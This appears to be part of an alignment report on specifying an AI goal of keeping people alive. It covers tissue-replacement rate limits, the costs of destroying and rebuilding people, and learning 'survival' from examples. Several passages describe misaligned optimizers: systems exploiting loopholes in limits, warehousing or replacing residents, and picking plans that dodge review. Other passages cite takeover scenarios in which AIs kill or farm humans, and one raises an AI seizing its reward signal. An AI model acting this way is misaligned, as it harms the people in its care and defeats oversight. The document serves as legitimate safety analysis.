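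The system might move the teacher along the Combined Spectrum by improving her. The history goal doesn't require likeness, so it would be met even if the result were a calmer, cleverer woman with almost nothing of the teacher's character. The likeness goal would do better if it compared her with the first scan, but it might still allow some of these changes, because it permits ordinary change and people do become calmer over ten years.

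A limit on how much a system may change a person may need to cover improvements too. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), which examines how technology might transform a person, argues that the loss of connectedness depends on how large a change is, not on whether it makes the person better or worse, so a sudden and drastic improvement could also replace someone. The philosopher Raymond Martin imagines an operation that turns you into the person you most want to be but erases your memories. He thinks most people would accept it, even if it ended their identity. *The Diachronic Self* replies that most of them would survive, because their ideal selves would share their values, and values make up much of who they are. That might reassure the teacher if she had chosen the changes, but the system is choosing them.

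### How much of a body replaces itself

Designers could look to biology for a safe rate, but the answer depends on what they count.

Atoms would be a poor unit for limiting how fast a person's body may be replaced. An adult holds roughly 40 litres of water and replaces two or three litres of it a day, so a limit of 1% of a person's atoms a day would rule out drinking a normal amount of water.

Cells are more stable, and researchers can date them because nuclear tests above ground nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the early 1960s, and the level has fallen since. A new cell takes carbon into its DNA when it forms and mostly keeps it, so the amount of carbon-14 in the DNA shows roughly when the cell formed. Using this method, Kirsty Spalding, Jonas Frisén and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm found that neurons in the human cerebral cortex are about as old as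 the person. In 2013 they estimated that each hippocampus, a structure needed for forming new memories, gains about 700 neurons a day, a turnover of 1.75% a year among the cells that renew. That result is disputed, since Shawn Sorrells and colleagues reported in 2018 that they could find almost no young neurons in adult hippocampi. The Stockholm group also estimated that about 1% of heart muscle cells are replaced each year at the age of 25, and 0.45% at 75.

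The nightly repairs would therefore run about 200 times faster than even the disputed rate for the hippocampus. A limit set at the natural rate for the cortex would allow no neurons there to be replaced, so it would rule out any future treatment that rebuilt the cortex after a stroke.

Current medical treatments change very little of the brain. In early trials for Parkinson's disease, surgeons have injected a few million cells grown from stem cells into patients' brains. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a graft of five million cells equals about 0.006% of that number, and it adds cells without removing any. A cochlear implant bypasses damaged cells in the inner ear and stimulates the auditory nerve, so it replaces a function without replacing brain tissue. Larger repairs are still a long way off. In the blog post *Brain Replacement*, Sterling says that replacement tissue appears to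 work in preliminary mouse experiments, but that nobody has set out a complete method for humans.

People seem able to survive much more replacement in the rest of the body than in the brain. Parfit imagines that he is partly paralysed and that his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft Parfit's head onto his twin's body. He thinks he should accept. He also thinks that anyone convinced that the resulting person would be him would regard the new torso and limbs like any lesser transplant. People who believe they are their whole bodies would disagree, but for most people a limit on replacement matters mainly for the brain.

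### A limit of 1% a day

A rate limit sets a speed, and a system that benefits from new tissue has a reason to go at that speed. Let x be the percentage of the teacher's brain that the system replaces each day. Her old tissue falls steadily from 100% to nothing over 100/x days. Counting one unit of exposure for each percent of old tissue on each day, the total exposure to the risk that old tissue fails is

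½ × 100 × (100/x) = 5,000/x

The total is 5,000 at 1% a day and 10,000 at half that speed. Any slower pace adds risk, so the system chooses the fastest pace the rule allows. It would leave a margin only if it might overshoot by mistake. If it can measure tissue to within 0.01 percentage points, it aims for 0.99% a day and finishes on the 102nd night.

These figures assume that the system removes old tissue first. If it couldn't tell old tissue from new and removed 1% of the brain at random each night, 0.99ⁿ of the original would be left after n nights. Half of the original brain would be gone after 69 nights and 99% after 459.

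The limit's wording leaves other gaps. If "a day" means a calendar day, the system can replace 1% just before midnight and another 1% just after. It can also replace both hippocampi in one day, because together they weigh less than 14 grams, which is 1% of a 1.4-kilogram brain. The limit would have to apply separately to each region, over any 24-hour period.

The designers might instead cap the lifetime total at 20% of the brain. The cap stops the nightly repairs once it is reached, but the system may use the whole allowance in the first 20 days. If the teacher then has a stroke in year five, the system can't give her any new tissue. A system that predicted the stroke might save some of the allowance, but only if saving it had a greater expected benefit than replacing healthy tissue now.

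A cap on replacements also gives the system a reason to split each one into a removal and a later addition. It could remove tissue under the entry for surgery, wait a month, and add tissue under the entry for growth. To prevent this, the designers could require 80% of her original tissue to survive. But then a stroke that destroyed 30% of her brain would count as a failure that no treatment could undo. If the goal were pass/fail, the system would then have no reason to keep her alive.

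Another possibility is to make the system wait until the teacher's own functioning has made the new tissue part of her. According to *The Diachronic Self*, a new part becomes ours through mutual support, feedback, adaptation and a tendency to return to balance after a disturbance. A forklift truck doesn't become part of its driver, even if she depends on it for food, because the truck hardly depends on her. Her muscles, by contrast, need her blood and skeleton as much as she needs her muscles. A powered exoskeleton strapped to her body would be a device, but one that was wired into her nervous system and grew stronger with practice might be part of her.

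Human neurons mature slowly, so integrating 1% of the brain could plausibly take six months. At that rate, replacing the whole brain would take 50 years.

| Rule | Original tissue left after 100 days | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a day, old tissue first | None | None |
| 1% a day, chosen at random | 37% | Almost none |
| 1% a day, lifetime cap of 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 1% at a time, six months to integrate | 99% | 80% |

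The last two rules give the same result after ten years, but the waiting period still allows treatment for a stroke in year five.

It depends on a test for integration, however, and an exact duplicate might pass any such test within minutes, because it would already have all the connections and settings of the tissue it replaced. *The Diachronic Self* notes that the Teletransporter replaces all of a person's matter without changing how he functions. The paper also counts a partly integrated part as ours while integration is still increasing, so a system could start the next step as soon as the last part had begun to integrate. The designers would have to give the teacher new tissue without connections and require that it form them through her own activity.

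### Whether slowness matters in itself

Parfit compares two ways of replacing a defective brain. In Case One, surgeons perform a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting a replica of that part. In Case Two, they remove all the parts first and then insert all the replicas. In both cases, the same new cells end up in the same places. If a person's survival requires the continued existence of enough of his brain, he survives Case One and dies in Case Two. Parfit doubts that the difference between the cases can matter, since it is only whether the surgeons alternate between removing and inserting parts.

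The order matters more than Parfit suggests. A house stays standing if builders replace its pillars one at a time, but collapses if they remove them all at once. Parfit could answer that a collapse matters because of the damage it does, and that nothing is missing at the end of Case Two, though his opponents think the person is missing.

*The Survival of the Sentient* (Unger, 2000) tests whether we believe we would survive the replacement of our upper brain. In Unger's scenario, your heart will stop next month and lack of oxygen will kill your upper brain. Surgeons will then put an exact duplicate of it, made of matter that was never yours, into your living body. You can choose to accept significant pain now to spare the resulting person from torture. Unger thinks that if you cared only about yourself, you would rationally refuse, which suggests that you don't expect to be that person. In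 an earlier abstract, for *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value*, Unger (1990) complains that Parfit, Lewis and others "vastly" underrated physical continuity.

The test is harder to apply to the nightly repairs. Each evening, the teacher would surely accept some pain to spare the woman who will wake the next morning with 99% of that evening's brain. But if she were asked on the first evening to do the same for the woman who will wake on the hundredth morning, her answer would depend on whether she already believed that a person can survive gradual replacement.

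It is at least coherent to believe that a person would survive the gradual replacement of their body but not teleportation. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber defends a similar position about moving minds to computers, that people could rationally expect to survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying.

Slow replacement and continued functioning usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a machine could replace 1% of the teacher's brain every second while the rest kept working. The process would take less than two minutes, and she could hold a conversation throughout. Now suppose the system cools her until her brain's electrical activity stops, as surgeons do when they repair the aorta, and keeps her that way while it replaces 1% a day for 100 days. This obeys the rate limit, yet it looks much more like Case Two, because no new part ever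 joins a working brain. If people feel safer about the two-minute version, they probably value keeping the brain working rather than spreading the replacement over many days.

Replacing the brain slowly still has practical benefits. Real tissue needs time to form connections, and the teacher needs time to notice that something is wrong and ask the system to stop. If faults in the new cells take 30 days to cause symptoms, a system that replaces 1% of her brain a day will have replaced about 30% before anyone sees the first sign. A system that replaces 1% every six months will have replaced only 1%.

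## Whether rebuilding people would cost less than keeping them alive

If a system's goal is met equally well by a resident or her replica, the system will destroy and rebuild her only if doing so saves more resources than it uses, including energy, equipment and time.

Rebuilding people could save resources in several ways. Nobody has to feed or house a resident while she exists only as a record, and a record may be easier to send to Mars than a body. Backups reduce the loss from accidents, and building a healthy body may take fewer resources than curing a sick one. The system can build its replicas wherever land and power are cheapest.

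Rebuilding people saves upkeep only if they are stored as data for a time before they are rebuilt. If the machine destroys the engineer at noon and completes an exact replica a minute later, the replica will need food, housing and medicine for as many years as the engineer would have. An instant exchange therefore leaves upkeep costs unchanged and adds the cost of a scan and an assembly, so it costs less overall only if it saves more than that elsewhere.

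### The energy in a body

An adult who eats a little over 2,000 kilocalories a day uses energy at about 100 watts. Over 80 years, or 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 2.5 × 10¹¹ joules.

A body of 70 kilograms contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Pulling a water molecule apart into its three atoms takes nearly 10 electronvolts, or about 3 per atom, and the figure for fat is nearer 4. Suppose the machine spends 3 electronvolts on every atom. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so building a body takes

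7 × 10²⁷ × 3 × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁹ joules

A perfectly efficient machine would use about 3.4 × 10⁹ joules, or one seventy-fifth of the energy the person would get from food in an 80-year life. At 100 watts, she would use that much in 13 months, so taking her apart saves energy if she stays in storage for longer than that. A machine that is only 1% efficient would use 3.4 × 10¹¹ joules, which is more than she would get from food in her lifetime, and she would have to stay in storage for more than 107 years to save energy.

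The figure of 3 electronvolts is probably too high. It is based on a machine that breaks every bond in its raw materials, recovers no energy when new bonds form, and assembles the body's water atom by atom. Adding about 40 litres of ready-made water would leave only 3 × 10²⁷ atoms to place. The theoretical minimum is lower still. Burning all the fat and protein in a body would release a little under 10⁹ joules, and a machine that started from water, carbon dioxide and other simple compounds would have to supply roughly that much, which is about the energy in three months' food.

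Nobody knows how efficient such a machine would be, but 1% is not an absurd guess. A child eats about 4.5 × 10¹⁰ joules of food by the age of 18, and about 2% of it ends up stored in the adult body. (Most of the rest kept the child alive in the meantime.)

The 100-watt figure is the weakest input because it covers only the energy in food. Farming, heating, transport and hospitals use far more, and average energy use worldwide is a little over 2,000 watts per person, counting all fuels. The break-even times change a great deal if the system saves all of this energy.

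| What the system counts | Perfect machine | 1% efficient machine |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy, every atom assembled | 13 months | 107 years |
| Food energy, water added ready-made | 5½ months | 46 years |
| All energy use, every atom assembled | 20 days | 5 years |

Under the town's ten-year plan, a machine that assembles every atom has to be about 11% efficient to break even if the town saves only on food. If the town can also switch off its heating and close its hospital, the machine has to be only about 0.5% efficient.

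Comparing energy use alone is also misleading, because energy from food costs much more than energy from electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to assemble a person at 1% efficiency costs about $9,300. Someone who spends $10 a day on food spends that much in two and a half years.

A fuller formula includes the scan and the record. Let S be the cost of scanning a resident, A the cost of assembling her with a perfect machine, η the machine's efficiency, u the yearly cost of her upkeep and m the yearly cost of maintaining her record. Storage breaks even after

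t = (S + A/η)/(u − m)

years. If the record costs as much to keep as the resident does, storage never pays. The table sets S and m to zero, and with present equipment that is badly wrong.

### What it costs to record a brain

Neuroscientists already make detailed records of small pieces of brain. Their aim is a connectome, the complete map of the connections between neurons (Jain and Lichtman, 2026). The usual method destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section with an electron microscope and use software to trace the neurons from one image to the next.

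*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human brain recorded at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The largest piece of human brain recorded in enough detail to see the connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The recording takes up 1,400 terabytes, and people had fully checked only 104 of the cells in the original release.

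*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a blog post written with help from an AI model, estimates that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need four years to image a whole mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until cheaper optical microscopes can see the connections, might reduce the cost to about $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined the fast optics with the fine resolution that this estimate assumes.

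If the town spends $50,000 a year on each resident, storing one for ten years saves $500,000. Even the $4 billion scan would have to become 8,000 times cheaper to match that saving, before counting the cost of the assembler. The scan would also take a prohibitive amount of energy. If each electron microscope drew only one kilowatt, scanning one person would take 6 × 10¹⁵ joules, about as much energy as 24,000 people get from food in their lifetimes.

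These prices cover only the imaging, and tracing the neurons costs extra. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of fully reconstructing a neuron at about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome in 1986. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price could keep falling quickly. The research organization E11 Bio labels neurons with molecular barcodes so that software can match up their fragments, and it expects to make whole-brain maps at least 100 times cheaper (E11 Bio, 2024). Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio aims for a complete mouse connectome in five years for $100 million. At the same price per cubic millimetre, a human connectome would still cost $240 billion.

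The estimates also leave out much of what an assembler would need. A cube 10 nanometres across holds about 100,000 atoms, and the scan reduces it to two bytes. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons but very little of their chemistry, such as which receptors are at a connection and how strongly it responds. The blog post warns that someone might discover that a scan missed an important molecule only after the brain no longer exists. None of the figures include the other 98% of the body. No one can check the estimates against a finished case because, as Nowinski notes, the data for a complete human connectome at this scale do not exist.

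Storing the record is expensive too. Tom's Hardware's *Full scan of 1 cubic millimeter of brain tissue took 1.4 petabytes* estimates that a scan of a whole brain would take up 1.6 zettabytes, and that one copy would need $48 billion worth of the cheapest consumer hard drives. If each drive holds 30 terabytes and draws 7 watts, running them takes about 370 megawatts, as much power as 3.7 million people get from their food. Zanichelli and colleagues mention software that compresses such images by up to 128 times, which would cut the power to 2.9 megawatts, as much as 29,000 people get from their food.

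The wiring diagram is much smaller than the images, at a few petabytes according to the blog post. Three petabytes would fit on 100 drives drawing 700 watts in total, so storing even this condensed record would take seven times as much power as the resident uses. The system could unplug the drives to avoid using that power, but it would have to copy their data from time to time before they failed.

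### Transport, accidents and cures

An instant exchange has to save energy in some other way, most likely by replacing a long journey. Lifting the engineer's 70 kilograms out of Earth's gravity takes at least 4.4 × 10⁹ joules, slightly more than a perfect machine would use to build her on Mars. If her share of the ship, with its air and food, weighs five tonnes, the minimum rises to about 3 × 10¹¹ joules, which is close to what a 1% efficient machine would use. Real rockets need several times the minimum, so the machine could easily use less energy. It would save less on Earth, where a flight from London to New York burns roughly 6 × 10⁹ joules of fuel per passenger. A machine would need to be nearly 60% efficient to use less than that.

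The record must also be sent to Mars. Over a link carrying a billion bits a second, which is faster than any present link to Mars, 2.4 zettabytes would take about 600,000 years to send, and three petabytes would take nine months. Parfit's traveller arrived within the hour because the story set no limit on how much data the radio could carry. With anything like present radios, the engineer would get there sooner by ship.

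Backups save money if they let the system spend less on preventing accidents. They also lead it to take more risks, as discussed in the case of the traveller who was copied first. Suppose the town loses three residents a year to accidents and, without backups, would spend up to $10 million to prevent each death. Over ten years, backups are worth at most $300 million. But the system doesn't know who will die, so it must scan all 5,000 residents to be able to replace 30. Backups therefore save money only if each scan costs less than $60,000, even if every resident needs just one in ten years and assembly is free.

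If replacement were used as a cure, only people who were ill would need to be scanned. The electricity to assemble a person at 1% efficiency would cost $9,300, which is already less than the cost of many operations, so if scanning became cheap, replacing the teacher could cost less than surgery. Replacement might also save money for years afterwards. If the system replaced a diabetic with a replica whose pancreas worked, it would no longer have to buy her insulin.

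Editing healthy people so that they need less energy saves much less. A replica who needed 80 watts instead of 100 would take over five years to save as much energy as a perfectly efficient machine used to rebuild them, and over 500 years if the machine were 1% efficient.

### Why free people are rarely the cheapest solution

The system could also save money without a scanner by choosing where people live. For example, it could bus all the original residents to one windowless building next to a power station and house them there. This would satisfy all four candidate goals, including the history goal, because none of them includes freedom.

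*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues against the hope that an AI with some pleasant-sounding goal would keep people around because they happen to serve that goal. Its example is an AI that values symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if its idea of symmetry somehow favoured human beings, the people alive today would not be the most symmetrical possible, so the AI could repeatedly clone whoever came closest. Letting the clones run around would not be the most efficient way to keep them, so they would probably end up in something like a farm.

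Soares and Yudkowsky compare people kept by an AI to hens kept by people. People keep hens because they have no better way of making eggs, but farmers who care mainly about the number of eggs have put the hens in miserable conditions and bred them to lay faster. Some farmers treat hens better because some people care about the hens as well as the eggs. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that an AI would keep people alive and well only if it cared about them at least a little.

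A goal to preserve people already refers to people, so it avoids the first step of this argument, but the later steps still apply. The headcount goal favors whichever human beings take the least matter and energy to have on date T, which are newborns. The atoms in one adult would make 20 babies. An ordinary pregnancy takes about 3 × 10⁸ joules of extra food, while feeding one resident for ten years takes a hundred times as much, so a system with this goal would have little need for the scanner. The likeness goal rules out the newborns, but it allows the system to keep everyone's match in a warehouse.

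The argument applies most strongly to an optimizer that pursues its goal as far as it can and has a use for whatever it saves. Farms spend little on their hens because eggs sell at a thin profit. It is less clear that an AI with far more resources than it needed for people would try to use fewer on them.

### A tiny share of an enormous total

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asks in his online forum post *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) how many people would die if AI systems whose goals went badly against their developers' intentions seized nearly all power. He expects such systems to expand industry on a huge scale, which would kill everyone as a side effect unless the systems had some reason to avoid it.

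Greenblatt thought that an AI that cared about people even very slightly could spare them from the expansion. Keeping them physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach, and keeping people only as uploads, minds running on computers, might take about a trillionth. Greenblatt still guessed that about half of all people would die, partly because killing them might help the AIs take over in the first place.

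The size of the share is plausible. If the expansion of the universe carries one part in five billion of those resources out of reach each year, a month's delay puts one part in 60 billion out of reach. Upkeep hardly matters at this scale, since feeding eight billion people takes 8 × 10¹¹ watts, about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the sun's output.

Another forum member, Raymond Arnold, doubted Greenblatt's claim that keeping people physically alive would take at most about a thousand times the resources needed for uploads. He found it implausible that looking after people for generation after generation could take so little compared with storing them and switching them on only if someone wanted to trade for them. Greenblatt answered that the AI would lose almost all of those resources at the start, by pausing while it gathered people into shelters. It would also have to gather people to scan them,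 so the delay would be similar. After that, giving humanity a whole star would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the total. Arnold accepted that the main question was how long the AI would have to wait at first and how much the wait mattered to it.

Arnold's other doubt bears more directly on replacement. Suppose an AI keeps people only because aliens might pay for them. It could satisfy most buyers by storing a record and rebuilding the people, or even their whole solar system, when a buyer appeared. Every buyer with what this report calls a likeness goal would accept the reconstruction. The AI would lose only the buyers with something like a history goal, who wanted the original people to have gone on living. Arnold thought that this was a strangely specific thing to care about. Greenblatt replied that people themselves care about it, and that anyone who wanted to help them would probably respect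 that.

In an open letter to future AI systems, Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) argues that sparing the living world might take fewer resources than destroying it and later bringing it back, and that resurrected people would be less inclined to trust the AI that had done this. The letter gives no figures. Judging by the sums above, the answer seems to depend heavily on how long the AI waits before it rebuilds.

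One commenter objected to measuring the resources needed to spare Earth as a share of everything within reach. If that share is a billionth, it may still amount to a galaxy, with its hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that cared slightly about people would still prefer the galaxy, unless its goals gave it a reason to divide its resources among the things it values.

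Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a fixed share of its resources however rich it is. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. Commenters answered that this reluctance might be peculiar to humans. Neither side has evidence about how such an AI would value things. Greenblatt later became less optimistic, and estimated a chance of about 35% that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough about people to spend even a ten-billionth of their resources on them.

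Soares, replying to the post, doubted that a weak concern for people would survive in a recognizable form, or that it would favour the people now alive. He expected most versions of selling backups to aliens to involve "a step most people would call 'death'". He asked what we should say if the AI sold several copies of you, if your copy started running only after billions of years, or if the buyers altered your mind before restoring you. Greenblatt defines death more narrowly. His definition includes uploading someone against her will, but not if she would be content with it on reflection. The residents whom the town's system destroyed in the first month might well count as survivors under that definition if their replicas woke up and said they didn't mind.

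### When a small difference decides

A system will keep a particular person instead of replacing her with a replica if, under its goal, keeping her is worth more than the resources that replacing her would save. Greenblatt argues that when the saving is a billionth of all resources, a very small value on keeping her may be enough. But the headcount and likeness goals place no value on keeping her over a replica, so under them any saving is enough reason to replace her.

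The headcount goal produces this result without a separate penalty on resource use, because the system can turn anything it saves into more people. Under the likeness goal, storing people scores better than keeping them alive if the wait until T is longer than the break-even time. If the machine is 1% efficient, scans take little energy and records take none to keep, the break-even time is about five years when storage saves all the town's energy use, and more than a century when it saves only food energy. If the goal sets no date, the savings eventually cover the energy needed to scan and rebuild people, however large it is.

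The unbroken-life goal rules out storing people and rebuilding them later. Replacing someone with a replica could still cost less than keeping them alive on a long journey or curing them, and this goal allows it if the system finishes the replica before destroying the original. The history goal rules out replacement however much it would save.

A small saving determines the choice only if both plans are about equally likely to work. Suppose a system with the likeness goal counts each failure as a loss of $10 million, and the machine would save $9,300 on the teacher's treatment. The system would use the machine only if its failure rate were at most about 0.1 percentage points higher than surgery's. If the machine failed more often than that, the system would choose surgery for the teacher until engineers made the machine reliable enough.

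The designers could instead set w themselves by charging the system a fixed penalty for each person it replaces. The penalty has to exceed the largest saving the system could ever find, and the saving from storage grows every year. If storage saves $50,000 a year, a $1 million penalty protects a resident who would be stored for less than 20 years. If she would be stored for longer, the system pays the penalty and takes her apart.

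## What an AI would learn from examples of people being kept alive

Designers who can't write the goal down could try to teach it instead. Suppose they give the town's system 100,000 medical histories, each labeled "survived" or "died". The system has to work out what the survivors have in common and then make it true of the residents.

But the survivors have several things in common, and "survived" could refer to any of them. After a woman recovers from pneumonia, for example, there is a living body with a mind, both like those she had before, the body developed from her earlier one, and nobody else matches her.

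| Example | Living body like theirs | Mind like theirs | Body grew out of theirs | Exactly one match | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman recovers from pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Survived |
| Man receives a donated kidney | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Survived |
| Man develops advanced dementia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Survived |
| Woman dies of a heart attack | No | No | No | No | Died |
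| Replica of the engineer on Mars | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |

Dementia destroys much of a person's mind while her body lives on, so designers who label such cases "survived" can teach the system that people can survive losing much of their minds. No real patient has ever kept her mind in a body that didn't grow out of her old one, so medical histories can't teach the system whether keeping the mind would be enough for survival.

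More examples of the same kind don't help. Let L be the hypothesis that the designers mean a living body like the person's, H the hypothesis that they mean a body that grew out of hers, and E the labelled examples. By Bayes' rule,

P(L | E) / P(H | E) = [P(L) / P(H)] × [P(E | L) / P(E | H)]

Both hypotheses predict every label equally well, so the last factor is 1. If the system initially assigned L twice the probability of H, it still does after 100,000 examples. If the designers could agree on whether a replica would count, that single answer could change the odds more than all the medical histories.

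### Simple concepts and narrow ones

Learners usually break such ties by preferring the simplest concept that fits. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* shows the danger of this with numbers. Someone tells you that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits all seven answers, but it also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" only seven. A list of 3, 5, 13 and 19 includes only those four, but it isn't a simple rule and it excludes every new number.

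A conservative concept is a learned category that is simple but admits as few things as possible beyond the examples. Arbital's main illustration is the burrito problem, in which an AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat after seeing five burritos and five other things. If none of the ten contained botulinum toxin, the simplest concept that fits them need not exclude it. The designers could add a poisoned burrito as a bad example, but the AI might then use ricin instead. If they added ricin, it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative concept would stay close to the five good burritos, which contained no poison, but still allow a sixth that differs from them in its molecules.

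Examples of outcomes to avoid have the same weakness when the goal is to keep people alive. Even if the designers label the teleporter trip to Mars "died", the system might still copy people first and kill the originals later.

A conservative concept of survival would require every feature that the survivors in the examples share, including a body that grew out of the earlier one. It would therefore exclude the replica even if the designers had never thought of replicas, as long as the system tracks where bodies come from.

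The concept would also include accidental features of the examples. Everyone in the medical histories lived on Earth, and nobody lived past 122. An engineer who reaches Mars by ship, or a resident who turns 123, would fall outside the concept just as the prime number 23 falls outside "primes from 3 to 19", and the system would have no reason to look after either of them. None of the survivors had a copy, so the concept would also require exactly one match, and the system would again have a reason to kill people's living copies.

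In the discussion below the page, one reader asks whether the idea is just a classifier that avoids false positives. Another suggests a formula that weights the false positive rate 100 times as heavily as the false negative rate and adds a penalty for complexity. This might not be enough, because the medical histories contain no replicas. The concept "a living body like hers" therefore produces no false positives on them, and the heavier weight doesn't penalize it. The learner also needs a penalty on how many possible cases its concept admits, including cases nobody has seen.

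### Familiar means and typical outcomes

Arbital treats conservative planning as a separate idea. A conservative planner prefers steps like those in earlier or approved plans, so it would buy ingredients and cook a burrito rather than build one with nanomachinery. In another example, an AI that can fly watches people play a game in which they run around on the ground. When it then has to move a box across a room, it stays on the ground as the players did.

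A planner like this would not use the replica machine, since no hospital has ever treated anyone by destroying and rebuilding them. But in 1940 it might also have refused to use penicillin, and it would refuse to give the teacher a new kind of laboratory-grown liver. If the new liver cured 95% of patients like her and ordinary surgery 80%, avoiding unfamiliar treatments would leave 15 more patients in every hundred uncured.

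A system that is conservative only about outcomes would make the opposite mistake. The teacher's replica is a healthy woman of sixty with an ordinary liver, like thousands of survivors in the examples. A woman with a new kind of liver is less like them, so the system would prefer the replica to the transplant.

| Plan | End state like past survivors' | Means like past treatments | Body grew out of hers |
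|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surgery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New kind of liver | Not quite | No | Yes |
| Replica | Yes | No | No |

If the system judges plans only by their end states and means, any rule that allows the liver must also allow the replica, unless the rule favors unusual end states over typical ones. The two plans differ in where the woman's body comes from, so the designers have to make that part of the outcome. The system would then aim for a healthy woman whose body grew out of the one that was ill. It could use new means, because a strange treatment would no longer be the only sign that it was replacing her.

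Arbital solves part of the problem by recommending that the concept be defined by real burritos rather than pictures of them, because a safe burrito and a poisonous one may look the same. A careful enough examination would find the poison, but no examination would reveal a perfect replica's origin, so the concept of keeping a person alive has to cover a body's past as well as its present state. The system would need reliable records of each body's history, and someone could lose or forge them.

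The designers would also have to decide how detailed the history should be. Every treatment is part of a body's history, so the new liver would look as unusual as before if the history were too detailed. But if it had too little detail, the concept would include the nightly repairs to the teacher's brain.

Designers can broaden the concept where they want to by choosing suitable examples. Patients with donated hearts and livers show that people can survive the replacement of a major organ, and patients who have had their aortas repaired show that people can survive half an hour without blood flow. No example includes a replaced brain, so the concept would stay narrow about brains. The examples should also cover whole lives rather than single treatments. If a concept of acceptable treatment permitted replacements as small as a graft for Parkinson's disease, and the system made one every night,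 it could replace the whole brain in about 46 years. A concept learned from whole lives would exclude this, because nobody in the examples ended up with a new brain.

Including history may also put the engineer on the more dangerous ship for no benefit, which was the drawback of the history goal on the trip to Mars.

Even a narrow concept can contain cases that nobody wants, and Arbital warns that a powerful optimizer may find them. Many people survive weeks of sedation in intensive care, so the examples would include some of them. If sedated people were easier to protect, the system could sedate all 5,000 residents, and each would look like an ordinary patient. Arbital suggests a definition of conservatism under which an option would count as exceptional if no other conservative option had the special property the optimizer was looking for. That might rule out sedating the town. But the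 page also points out that every event the AI plans is special in one respect, because the AI planned it.

### Asking before an unusual step

Arbital proposes that a system could flag any unusual step and let the user check it before going ahead, so the designers don't have to choose between refusing all new treatments and allowing all of them. The teacher's doctor might receive one request to implant a new kind of liver and another to build a copy of the teacher and destroy the original. The doctor could approve the liver and refuse the copy without having foreseen either.

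If the system flagged 200 steps a day and the doctor needed five minutes to check each one, she would spend nearly 17 hours a day on them. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce her work but let more of the unusual steps through unchecked.

A system that loses time while it waits for approval also has a reason to choose plans that won't be flagged for review. Hospitals already scan brains, anaesthetize patients and grow tissue, and undertakers cremate the dead. A system could build a replacement plan largely from these familiar steps, so the check has to cover the whole sequence and its result. The doctor's decision also depends on how the system describes its plan. She might approve a "whole-body transplant" but refuse the same plan if the request mentioned destroying the patient.

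Alternatively, the system could ask when its hypotheses disagree, whether or not the step is unusual. One commenter on the page connects conservative concepts with ambiguity detection and with "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner must report when it can't predict the answer. Such a system would ask about the replica, which counts as survival under L but not under H. It wouldn't need to ask whether the teacher would survive the transplant, because she would under both hypotheses. This saves the doctor's time, but it works only if H is among the system's hypotheses.

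### Christiano's doubts about examples

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016), commenting on the burrito problem, says he feels "hopeless" about getting an AI to extend a concept from examples to new cases in the way people intend. He prefers to define a burrito as whatever a judging process would identify as one, given enough time, and the process has to be one we can run. If the AI earns rewards when the process identifies what it made as a burrito, and "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, the AI can earn them reliably by making things that are definitely burritos, so nobody would have to build conservatism in.

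Yudkowsky replied that generalizing narrowly from a few burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal judge, who would have to recognize every poison. He also asked whether the AI might take control of the reward signal or use a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about.

Christiano answered that much depends on how powerful the judge has to be. If the judge checks only 1% of cases, it can use 50 times the resources on each that the AI used to produce it, and checking will still add only 50% to the total. He thought a judge modestly more powerful than the AI would probably be enough, though he wasn't sure. He called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

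A stronger judge would be better at finding a hidden scanner or a forged medical record. It may not be better at deciding whether a replica is the teacher, because philosophers who agree on all the physical facts still disagree about this. The people who set up the judge would have to settle the question first, or tell the judge to avoid plans that depend on the answer.

In an earlier comment, Christiano suggested that an AI could assign a probability to each hypothesis about what a burrito is, then make whatever is most likely to be one. In the teacher's case, a patient who recovers from surgery counts as a survivor under both L and H, while a replica counts only under L. Surgery succeeds 80% of the time and the machine 99.9%, so the machine is the better choice only if the probability of L is above about 80%. The medical histories don't change the probability of L, so the choice depends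 on the probability the system started with.

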